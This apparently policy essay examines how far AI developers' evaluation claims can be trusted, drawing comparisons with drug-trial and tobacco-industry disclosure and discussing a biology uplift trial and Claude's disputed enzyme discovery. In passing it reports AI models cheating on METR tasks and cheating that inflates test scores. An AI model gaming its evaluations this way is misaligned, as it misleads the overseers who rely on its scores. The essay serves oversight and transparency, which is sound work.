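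The ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. Astra scored 62.7% with a neutral harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own context management, which controls what information the model has available during a long task. Changing the harness in effect made this a different test, so the gap is not an error. The foundation published both scores, so readers can use the lower one to compare Astra with other companies' models and the higher one to judge what it can do with OpenAI's tools. If OpenAI had published only the 99.9% and kept the harness secret, the neutral result would have looked like a failed replication.

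How a tester scores cheating can matter even more. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures gives a lower estimate than counting them as successes. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is equivalent to about 21 months of progress if time horizons double every 4.6 months.

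This gap comes from the choice of scoring rule, and neither extreme is clearly right. A model that cheated did not do the task, but it might have done so honestly if it had tried. An assessor who cites any of the three figures should therefore also give the scoring rule. A company that changed only this rule could follow the rest of METR's method and still publish a very different number.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, the figures almost agree. Anthropic reports a score of 57.9% for Astra, while Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models from many developers, got 60% in its own run. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might gain from a low score for Astra, but a gap of 2.1 percentage points is weak evidence of bias. In a test with 100 tasks, it would be about two tasks, which a model could easily pass on one attempt and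 fail on the next. Small differences in the harness could have the same effect, so there is no reason to suspect an error by either company.

Outsiders' results can be fragile too. Sarkar ranked eight models by how consistently they described the structure of a prompt, then recalculated the ranking to see how much it depended on which prompts were in the sample. The worst model kept its place in 99% of the recalculations, but each of the top two did so in only 68%. When Sarkar combined overlapping rounds of testing by a different but equally reasonable rule, the results for four of the eight models changed. When a company and an outsider disagree, assessors should therefore not assume that the outsider is right.

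Outsiders could make these comparisons because they had access to both the model and the test. Agreement on Terminal-Bench is encouraging but only weak evidence that a company's unpublished biology tests are equally reliable.

### Cost and who can run the tests

Testing a model costs far less than training a leading one, which Bengio and colleagues put at hundreds of millions of dollars. Even a large study can have a single author, as Facchini's does. But an evaluator who wants to test every new model needs money, computers and access year after year, and these are harder to get outside rich countries.

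Adan and colleagues published a framework in November 2026 for judging who can evaluate AI independently. They ask who holds power over an evaluation, on what terms the evaluators have access, whether they have adequate resources, and whether they can publish and continue without anyone else's approval. They divide power into authority over the design of a test and authority over the computers, data, money and model access it needs, and an evaluator can have either without the other.

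They applied the framework to the twelve African projects mentioned earlier and to ten government institutes that took part in three joint tests. In each joint test, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Only the institutes from Kenya and Canada have no record of running a model in any of the three. Canada is rich, so national income cannot fully explain this. The documents do not show whether either country chose its role.

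Of the twelve African projects, only two reached high independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition using about 20 hours on high-end chips, paid for by a foundation. SAfriSenti, a South African university project, studied how well models detect feelings in tweets, using the universities' own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Both show that independent work can be cheap, but independence was probably much easier for them because neither was checking a frontier developer's claims.

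Uhura, a project by the African research community Masakhane, translated questions about science and truthfulness into six African languages and used them to test leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits, and several of the project's authors worked for the company. Masakhane designed the test and published the results independently, but it could not keep testing new models if the companies withdrew access. Credits are also unreliable for long-term monitoring because none of the access programmes that Adan and colleagues examined renews automatically. None of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish.

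This dependence can affect both the accuracy of the results and who gets credit for them. In the joint test of AI agents, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. Disagreement was usually highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could recognise mistakes in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring, and no Indian institute took part.

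Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their findings follow partly from their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for statistical conclusions. Their practical advice is still sound. They recommend that each participant in a joint test run models directly and lead at least one part of the test, with written access terms that last several years. Kenya could then repeat its fraud tests on a new model without waiting for another international exercise.

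### Scores, training runs and safety claims

Outsiders can check developers' scores on many public tests of ability by running the tests themselves, because the model, the questions and the testing software are all available. If an independent run gives roughly the same result, an assessor can be fairly confident that the developer did not invent its score, but the match does not show whether the test measures anything important.

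Repeating a training run is almost always impossible in practice, because even a government that could afford it would need data and methods that the developer keeps secret. Researchers can test some ideas, such as filtering the training data, on smaller models, but these experiments can't show whether a particular company filtered its own data properly. Checking that requires the company's records.

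A safety claim, such as Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5 and new kinds of weapon, usually combines several kinds of evidence with a judgement about what they mean. Repeating one of the tests and getting the same score would not show whether the conclusion was right. Claims about safeguards also depend on how staff respond to alarms, which no customer can observe.

Outsiders can still disprove a safety claim, for example by repeatedly getting around safeguards that a company says reliably block requests for malware. Confirming such a claim would take much broader access, which developers have not promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic 50% for replication in 2025 because the company promised to publish key evaluation materials but did not require anyone outside the company to repeat the evaluations.

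## What the files of drug and tobacco companies showed

Outsiders cannot measure how much a developer's published record leaves out if they can neither read its files nor repeat its tests. Researchers were able to measure this for drug and tobacco companies because drug companies had to give regulators results they did not have to publish, and lawsuits forced tobacco companies to hand over their internal papers.

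### Seventy-four trials of antidepressants

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application, and must file each trial's protocol in advance. The protocol fixes the method of analysis and the *primary outcome*, which is the result by which the FDA will judge the trial. After the trial, the company submits the results with the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians reanalyse.

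In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and compared them with medical journals. They looked for an article about each trial and asked the manufacturer if they found none.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
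|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials were positive (51%), compared with 48 of 51 in the journals (94%). Unpublished trials and favourable presentation contributed about equally to the difference. The FDA had judged 37 of the 51 published trials positive (73%), so the absence of the unpublished trials raised the share from 51% to 73%. Presenting 11 unfavourable trials as successes raised it to 94%.

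In each of those 11 trials, the drug failed on the primary outcome in the protocol. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave more prominence to a more favorable one. A peer reviewer who had only the manuscript could hardly have noticed this, because every number in it could be correct.

Turner and colleagues also compared *effect sizes*. An effect size here is the difference between the average result on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary. Overall, it was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. By the FDA's figures, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. The absence of the unpublished trials therefore explains roughly 0.06 of the increase, and the articles' more favourable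 numbers explain the other 0.04. Each drug still did better than a placebo, but the journals overstated by how much.

Turner and colleagues could not establish whether companies had withheld the missing results or journals had rejected them. Their count of unpublished trials is probably a little high, because they excluded articles that covered several trials at once.

The researchers could do this study only because the FDA had a list of the trials. Without it, they would have found 51 articles and had no way to count the other 23 trials. Readers of system cards now have no such list, so they can't count the evaluations that a developer ran but didn't report.

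### How reviewers got the Tamiflu reports

From the mid-2000s, governments spent billions of pounds stockpiling two flu drugs, Roche's Tamiflu and GlaxoSmithKline's Relenza. Much of the case for Tamiflu came from a 2003 article that pooled ten Roche trials. According to the article, the drug reduced hospital admissions by 59%, from 1.7% of patients to 0.7%. Roche had paid for the analysis and employed some of its authors.

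In 2006, Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, concluded that Tamiflu reduced complications such as pneumonia. It relied on an article covering ten trials. Three years later, a reader pointed out that only two of those trials had been published. The Cochrane reviewers asked the article's authors for the data, but they did not have it and referred the reviewers to Roche, the drug's manufacturer. *Multisystem failure* (Jefferson and Doshi, 2014) gives the reviewers' account.

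The reviewers wanted the clinical study reports, which companies write for regulators. These reports can be thousands of pages long and include the protocol and the plan for analysing the results. Roche first refused in October 2009 because another group was doing a similar analysis. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) describes a contract that Roche also proposed, which would have required the reviewers to keep all the data and the contract's existence confidential. They declined because they wanted to show readers the evidence for their conclusions.

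In December 2009, Roche publicly promised full reports "within the coming days". It released 3,195 pages, but none of the reports was complete. Over the next year and a half, it cited patient confidentiality, questioned the reviewers' independence and told them they already had all the detail they needed. In 2011, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gave the reviewers more than 20,000 pages after a freedom-of-information request, but nearly all of these reports were also incomplete. For at least 15 trials, Roche had never given the agency full reports, apparently because the agency had not asked for them.

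The companies relented in 2013, after a long campaign by the reviewers and the medical journal *BMJ*. GlaxoSmithKline sent 30 full reports and Roche sent 77. Jefferson and Doshi say the struggle lasted three and a half years. Torjesen (2014), in *Cochrane review questions effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors*, says four and a half, which is about the time between Roche's first refusal and the new review's publication in April 2014.

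### What the reports changed

The new review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), analysed 46 trials with more than 24,000 participants. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 but had no significant effect on hospital admissions. When people took it as a precaution, it prevented about one case of symptomatic flu for every 33 people. It caused vomiting in about one of every 22 adults treated, whereas the 2003 article had not reported any harms.

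The finding of "no significant effect" leaves open whether Tamiflu keeps people out of hospital. The best estimate for adults was an 8% reduction in admissions, but so few participants went to hospital that the uncertainty range ran from a 43% reduction to a 50% increase. The reviewers had shown only that the trials did not support the 59% figure.

Even the full reports could not settle Tamiflu's effect on pneumonia, because none of the trials had defined pneumonia and most relied on participants' own accounts of their illness. The files showed that Roche did not have the evidence either. Similarly, full access to Anthropic's files would not have shown whether Mythos 5's biological designs work.

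Some experts thought the reviewers were too negative. Peter Openshaw of Imperial College London objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane Review on Tamiflu and Relenza* that most of the trials covered previously healthy adults with seasonal flu. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* points to non-randomised studies of severely ill patients in which those who received the drug were less likely to die, and recommends stockpiling it for such patients. Jefferson and Doshi reply that many such studies lack data and don't account for patients who die early having less time to receive the drug. The review therefore weakened the original argument for the stockpiles but did not rule out every other argument for them.

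The FDA already had the full reports, and had called the benefits "modest" when it approved the drugs in 1999. It stated on Tamiflu's label that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications. In 2000, it told Roche that a promotional claim of 45% fewer secondary infections was "false or misleading". But the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the EMA continued to claim that the drug reduced complications. If a regulator with better access has already published a more cautious conclusion, an international panel should find out why before it repeats a company's claim.

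Full reports also take a lot of work to review. Cochrane reports that its group went through more than 160,000 pages in six years, whereas the UN Panel had about three months for its Preliminary Report. But the effort can be worthwhile. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes how German assessors checked documents from 16 drug assessments for 12 important details about methods and results. Clinical study reports gave complete information on 90% of these details, compared with 46% for journal articles.

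### Whether a sponsor's money affects the result

Company-sponsored studies favour the product more often across drugs and medical devices generally, although antidepressants and flu drugs could be unusually bad cases. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, Cochrane, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

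The sponsored studies looked at least as good as the others by the usual standards, and they were better at *blinding* (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who gets the real treatment). But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. An assessor who checks only whether a developer's test was technically sound could therefore miss this kind of bias.

The evidence on harms is much weaker. Only four papers compared how sponsored and independent studies reported harms, and the result was too uncertain to show a difference. Other research suggests that harms do get left out. Doshi and colleagues found serious adverse events in the Tamiflu reports that were missing from the published articles.

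A company might also get better results for an innocent reason, such as testing only drugs it has good grounds to believe in. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, accounted for this by examining psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs but had different sponsors. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had paid for the trial. Observable differences between the trials did not explain the gap, but selective publication accounted for an important part of it. Oostrom suggests that registering trials in advance may help.

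### Registration and its results

The United States opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004, a group of leading medical journals announced they would publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance. The registration rate rose by 73% within five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to report basic results.

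*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier study for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 others, 7 (47%) appeared with their unfavourable result intact, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The drugs' effect size was still larger in the journals than in the FDA's data (0.29 compared with 0.24), but the difference was half what it had been for the older drugs. When the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the difference disappeared.

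Turner and colleagues' list of 30 trials suggests that registration mattered. All 22 trials with a number in a public register reached a journal in some form, although two appeared only in a combined article that made them look positive. Of the eight without a number, six remained unpublished. This evidence is weak, because five of those six tested the same drug, vilazodone. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it even without them.

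Compliance with the rules is still poor. Turner and colleagues report that the American government has failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law, and that many journals still publish trials that researchers registered late or not at all. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* lists only 5 of 409 industry-sponsored trials as making their data available to others. The other 404 gave no access or offered it by some other route.

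### The tobacco companies' papers

Tobacco companies did not have to submit their research to a regulator, so outsiders learned what was in their files from leaks and lawsuits. In 1994, an anonymous sender gave Stanton Glantz, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, about 4,000 pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. In 1998, legal settlements with American states required the largest manufacturers to publish millions of pages. These papers showed that Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer had called nicotine addictive in 1963, though the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress in 1994 that they did not believe it was.

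The papers also contained unpublished test results. *Philip Morris toxicological experiments with fresh sidestream smoke* (Schick and Glantz, 2005) reconstructs research that Philip Morris carried out in the 1980s at a laboratory in Germany. The research compared the smoke from the burning end of a cigarette, which other people in a room breathe, with the smoke that a smoker inhales. Gram for gram, the smoke from the burning end was about four times as toxic. The company had this evidence while the public was still arguing about whether passive smoking was harmful.

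Review articles kept the argument over passive smoking going. Barnes and Bero examined 106 of them in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). They found that 29 of the 31 articles whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). The difference remained after they controlled for the articles' quality, topic, year and peer review. Companies may have picked authors who already agreed with them, so the figures do not prove that money changed anyone's mind.

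Reviews by authors with industry ties were seven times as likely as other reviews to conclude in the industry's favour, a far larger difference than Lundh and colleagues found for drugs. This matters to international assessments because they are also reviews, and two groups can read the same studies and reach opposite conclusions. The Safety Report is partly protected because none of its writers lists a developer as an employer.

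### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), written by experts convened by the state's governor, uses the tobacco industry as a warning about companies that know more than the public about their products' risks. The comparison with AI developers is fair in that respect. The report recommends more transparency and outside checks on what developers report.

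The drug studies point to a specific gap in AI, where no public body has a full list of the tests that a developer ran on a model, with the original plans and results. The EU's AI Office comes closest because it can demand documents, but developers do not have to file a protocol with it before each test. Even drug regulators sometimes had incomplete data, as the EMA did with its Tamiflu reports.

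A register of AI tests could work in a similar way. Before a test, the developer would file the question, the model version, the harness, the scoring rule and the score that would count as worrying. Afterwards, it would have to report the result, whatever it was. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, so it matters whether a tester picks the scoring rule before or after seeing the results.

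Registering AI tests would be harder than registering drug trials, because a drug trial takes months and needs hundreds of patients, while a developer can run many AI tests in an afternoon. A developer that had to register only the tests it planned to cite could try them all privately, then register the ones it expected to pass. Requiring it to register every run would make the list too long to read. A workable rule would probably cover all tests for a few specified dangers from a fixed point in a model's development, and let an auditor check the register against the developer's computer logs.

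Delay in getting evidence is a bigger problem for AI than for drugs. Roche ran its Tamiflu trials in the late 1990s, and reviewers could still use the reports in 2014 because the drug had not changed. An AI developer may replace a model within a year. A panel that needed four years to get the test records would learn something about the company's honesty but little about the models then in use.

Secrecy is also easier to justify for some AI records than for drug trial reports. Roche's concern about patient privacy was reasonable, but a company can remove names from a trial report. A transcript containing a working attack is harder to make safe. That argument does not apply to a list of tests, their dates or most of the scores.

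AI is in one way easier to check than drugs, because an outsider can test a public model in days for a modest sum, while a new flu trial would need thousands of patients. The incentives also differ. Drug and tobacco companies had a clear interest in hiding harm, but an AI developer may gain customers or investors by advertising a dangerous ability. The 32% figure from the antidepressant study therefore can't be used to correct AI test results.

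The tobacco comparison also suggests deliberate deception, though there is no comparable evidence of this against AI developers. Several have published findings that embarrassed them, and the record of the 2026 break-ins suggests that companies failed to look more than that they lied. But most of the evidence against the tobacco industry became public only when its files did, decades after the companies wrote them.

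## Whether dependence raises or lowers assessed risk

An assessment that relies on AI developers' evidence could overstate or understate risk. It is hard to tell which a developer would prefer, because the ability that makes a model dangerous is often what makes it worth buying. A model that finds security flaws, for example, is useful to both defenders and attackers. Critics therefore accuse developers both of exaggerating risk and of understating it. The incentive was clearer for antidepressant manufacturers, who benefited when selective reporting made their drugs look more effective than they were.

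### The case that developers overstate risk

The computer scientist Yann LeCun made this accusation in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude. He told a US senator alarmed by the report that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written to suit themselves. LeCun thought such companies were using dubious studies to get rid of open models. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released the weights of its own models, so his employer also had an interest.

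Developers might overstate risk without anyone lying. A company that calls its model dangerous also tells customers and investors that it is powerful, and a claim hedged with "we cannot rule out" is almost impossible to disprove. If governments respond with new rules, a large company can afford compliance staff more easily than a start-up can. Strict rules might also prevent anyone from releasing model weights, since nobody can recall a downloaded model. The staff who write the warnings may be sincere, but people who worry about AI are probably more likely to take jobs in AI safety and may be quicker to read an ambiguous result as alarming.

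Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* applies the argument to biology. Cremieux accuses Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk on "poor public evidence of biological competence", and predicts heavy regulation that would slow the search for new treatments. The post is a polemic, but its complaint about public evidence is partly fair, because Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 describes the results of its attack-planning trials mostly in words like "moderate".

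In a milder version of this argument, risk is overstated because of the tests rather than the companies' motives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how useful AI is in real work. If so, developers could report every score honestly and still make their models look more dangerous than they are.

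Calling a product dangerous can also hurt its developer. Anthropic's classifiers block paying customers who ask about biology. According to Tucker and colleagues, in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce made Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide for 18 days. Whatever prompted the order, a company that stresses how dangerous its models are can't count on governments not to intervene. The new American state laws put most of their duties on large developers, so they place little burden on small rivals. These facts weaken the argument about regulation more than the one about attracting investors.

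### The case that developers understate it

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that they don't have to share, and have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Some evaluators have also disputed particular claims by developers. Ajeya Cotra of METR, for example, disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that it had not crossed its threshold for accelerating AI research.

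A developer that finds a serious danger may have to delay a launch or build expensive safeguards, so it has a reason not to search too thoroughly. It can also leave out awkward results and choose not to disclose its strongest models or its accidents.

Testing can be weak unintentionally. A team with a week left before a launch will stop trying new prompts when the week is over, and poor prompts usually make a model look less capable than it is. Some errors make a model look more capable than it is, such as when it has memorised the questions or cheated.

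### The case that it depends on the claim

Developers gain most by exaggerating what their models can do and playing down what went wrong. If they follow these incentives, test scores and discoveries will look too impressive, while incidents and failed safeguards will look too rare. An assessment based on this evidence would overstate how capable AI is and understate how often it misbehaves. These errors would not cancel out, because a government might then spend too much preparing for highly capable AI hackers and too little supervising the agents its own offices use.

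The method can also affect whether evidence overstates or understates risk. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) suggest that written tests may exaggerate how much AI helps beginners, and that their own laboratory trial "may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve".

Tucker and colleagues object that the UN Panel emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives much less space to the everyday harms of existing systems. They link this to the research interests of some prominent members, not to the developers. But relying on developers' evidence could strengthen the same tendency, because developers publish far more about biological weapons than about, say, unfair decisions in welfare offices.

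### One model, ten set-ups

The same results can support either bias. Suppose a company tests whether a model can carry out a dangerous task. It tries ten set-ups with different prompts, tools and time limits, and the success rates are spread evenly from 10% to 40%. The company could report the best set-up (40%), the average (25%) or the weakest (10%), and each number would be true. If its policy requires stronger safeguards at 30%, only the 40% figure would trigger them, although four of the ten set-ups reach that level.

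The right number depends on the question. An attacker with plenty of time will look for the best set-up, so 40% is the most relevant number for a worst case, while the average is more relevant to an ordinary user who does not know which set-up works best. If the percentages were instead the share of attacks that a safeguard stops, attackers would choose the method it stops least often, so the relevant number would be 10%, and reporting 40% would understate the danger. A company that always published its highest percentage would therefore make its models look more dangerous in tests of ability and safer in tests of safeguards.

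Chance alone can produce this spread. If all ten set-ups had a true success rate of 25% and the company made 20 attempts with each, the best would score about 40% on average and the worst about 11%. A company that searched in good faith for the best set-up would report a number that is much too high. It could correct this by running the best-scoring set-up again and reporting only the new attempts.

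### Biology: 153 beginners in a laboratory

Several developers warned in 2025 that AI might help beginners make biological weapons. Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether AI gives beginners this kind of help in a real laboratory.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the internet plus models without safety classifiers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked for eight weeks in summer 2025 on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind not known to cause disease. Participants had safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

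| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Success with AI relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 times (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 times, not statistically significant |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 1.28 times, statistically significant |
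| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main result is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The 95% range in the first row runs from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI raising it 2.6 times. Starting from 6.6%, that is anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

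Other results point to a modest benefit. People with AI finished the cell task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The 1.42 estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, but it suggests that very large effects were unlikely.

The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants with AI lost some confidence in it between the second and eighth weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

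This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point, because models from the same period were already beating experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. But like developers, specialists and leading forecasters had expected more. In a companion survey, they predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both rates, so part of their mistake was underestimating how hard the work is. The 2.25-fold increase they expected from AI is still within the trial's range.

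The trial does not refute the developers' warnings either. A company that says it "cannot rule out" meaningful help is expressing uncertainty, and Hong and colleagues could not rule it out. An assessment would overstate the evidence if it treated that warning as evidence that AI already gave beginners a lot of help, and would understate the risk if it cited 5.2% against 6.6% as proof that AI gave none.

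Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants could not study at home or ask anyone for advice, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials. The models tested are also more than a year old, so the trial provides little evidence about Mythos 5.

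The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but no authority over the trial's design. The funding is relevant because a finding of little effect would suit a company that wants to play down risk. However, the funding is unlikely to have affected the measurements, because the people who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

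### Scientific discovery: the enzymes Claude found

Claims of scientific discovery matter to a risk assessment because they suggest how soon AI might do research without people. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

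According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 to study more closely. One agent noticed short repeated pieces of DNA beside one of these genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic does not yet know what the new system does, and Dario Amodei called the finding "preliminary" when he mentioned it to the UN Security Council.

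Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Irish Times, Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022, and a 2023 patent filing that covers them lists him as a co-inventor. He had not yet published his work on them, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper with Claude, and he worried that Anthropic had used the drafts to train later models.

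Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists could not read them. It said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre found it striking that Claude had supported the finding with the same 2022 experiment his team had used. This overlap is weak evidence of copying, since anyone studying these viruses might have used the same data.

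Mestre later told CNN that he could not demonstrate that Anthropic had taken his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which carries the CNN report, he says it is more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's wording suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin notes in the same report that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still sees "a real shift", because the model had to judge for itself what was interesting.

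Outsiders can check some parts of the claim much more easily than others. Biologists can look for the repeats in viral DNA, and Mestre can show dated records of his own work. To judge how autonomous Claude was, outsiders would need the exact prompts, which Anthropic's scientists did not describe, and a record of when people stepped in. Only Anthropic's training records could show whether Mestre's drafts were in the model's training data.

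The word "autonomously" is probably too strong on the present evidence. Anthropic's scientists chose the type of enzyme and gave the agents five examples, and people analysed and tested the finding afterwards. The company also had a commercial reason to describe the result favourably, because investors expected it to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. An assessor who repeated the word without these details would make AI look closer to doing research independently than the evidence shows.

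### Hacking, incidents and the speed of research

The charge of exaggeration is least convincing for hacking, because the UK institute, which sells no models, found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a computer network. The report LeCun was criticising includes Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the hackers' work. His suspicion is more convincing for that figure, because outsiders have not been able to check it.

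The evidence clearly suggests that assessments undercount incidents, because several break-ins were not yet public when the UN Panel published its Preliminary Report. A company could exaggerate an incident to make its model look powerful, but disclosing incidents several months late can only make the current count too low.

Anthropic gave two different impressions of research automation within a week. The 26% in its R&D Automation Index would appeal to investors, while the Opus 5.5 card's statement that AI had not doubled the pace of research would reassure a regulator. An assessor who quoted only one would mislead readers.

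### Data that would show the direction

A register of AI tests would allow a comparison like the one Turner and colleagues made with the FDA's files. Suppose a developer registers 40 tests of dangerous abilities before running them, and 10 of them (25%) give worrying results. If its system card reports 20 of the tests, including 8 of the worrying ones, 40% of the reported results are worrying and the card overstates the danger. If only 2 of the 20 reported results are worrying, the share is 10% and the card understates the danger.

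Hong and colleagues show how registration helps even when plans change. They registered the trial before participants started, and registered their analysis plan later, before they knew who had used AI. After the laboratory work, but still without knowing who had used AI, they cut the amount of virus that participants had to produce to a fifth of the original requirement. They disclosed the change and gave a practical reason for it. If a developer changed a pass mark privately, readers could not tell whether it had an equally good reason or was trying to get a particular answer.

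Registration would not reveal that a test was too weak, because a company could register a weak test and report the results honestly. To detect this, outsiders would need to test the same models with the same access and compare many pairs of scores. If neither side's scores tended to be higher, the developer's score would be the lower one about half the time. If it were lower in 16 of 20 tests of dangerous abilities, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since it produces a split at least that uneven in only about one of every 85 sets of 20 tests. If the same developer's scores were usually higher than the outsiders' on tests of coding, which customers care about, that would be strong evidence that the bias depends on the claim being tested.

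As another check, assessors could start with published system cards, collect every score that a company compared with a fixed threshold, and count how many fall just below it. Mythos 5 scored just below the threshold on one virology task, but that means nothing by itself, especially as the model scored well above the threshold on the other. But if dozens of scores from many companies fell just below their thresholds and few fell just above, that pattern would suggest that developers adjust their tests or stop trying once a model is safely below the threshold. The comparison should include only thresholds that the company set before the test.

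An auditor could check a developer's incident disclosures by searching a random sample of its transcripts. If the auditor found 3 break-ins in a random tenth of the transcripts, the full set would probably contain about 30, though with so few cases the true number could easily be 10 or 80. Even a rough estimate would show whether a developer that had disclosed only two was missing most of its incidents.

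## How two chemical-risk panels treated unpublished company studies

Auditors could run checks like these on a developer's records, but an international panel normally cannot see those records. Two expert panels connected with the World Health Organization (WHO) have handled the same problem in opposite ways. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), WHO's cancer agency, uses only publicly available evidence, much as the Safety Report does for AI. The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), which WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), accepts companies' unpublished studies in confidence.

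Both panels have assessed glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup. In March 2015, IARC classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016, JMPR concluded that glyphosate in the diet was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

### How IARC reaches a verdict

About a year before a meeting, IARC announces which substances it will assess and invites anyone, including manufacturers, to send in relevant studies. Its staff search the literature and choose a Working Group of outside scientists. The group for glyphosate and four other pesticides had 17 members. They wrote drafts in advance, then met in Lyon for eight days to revise them and agree on each classification.

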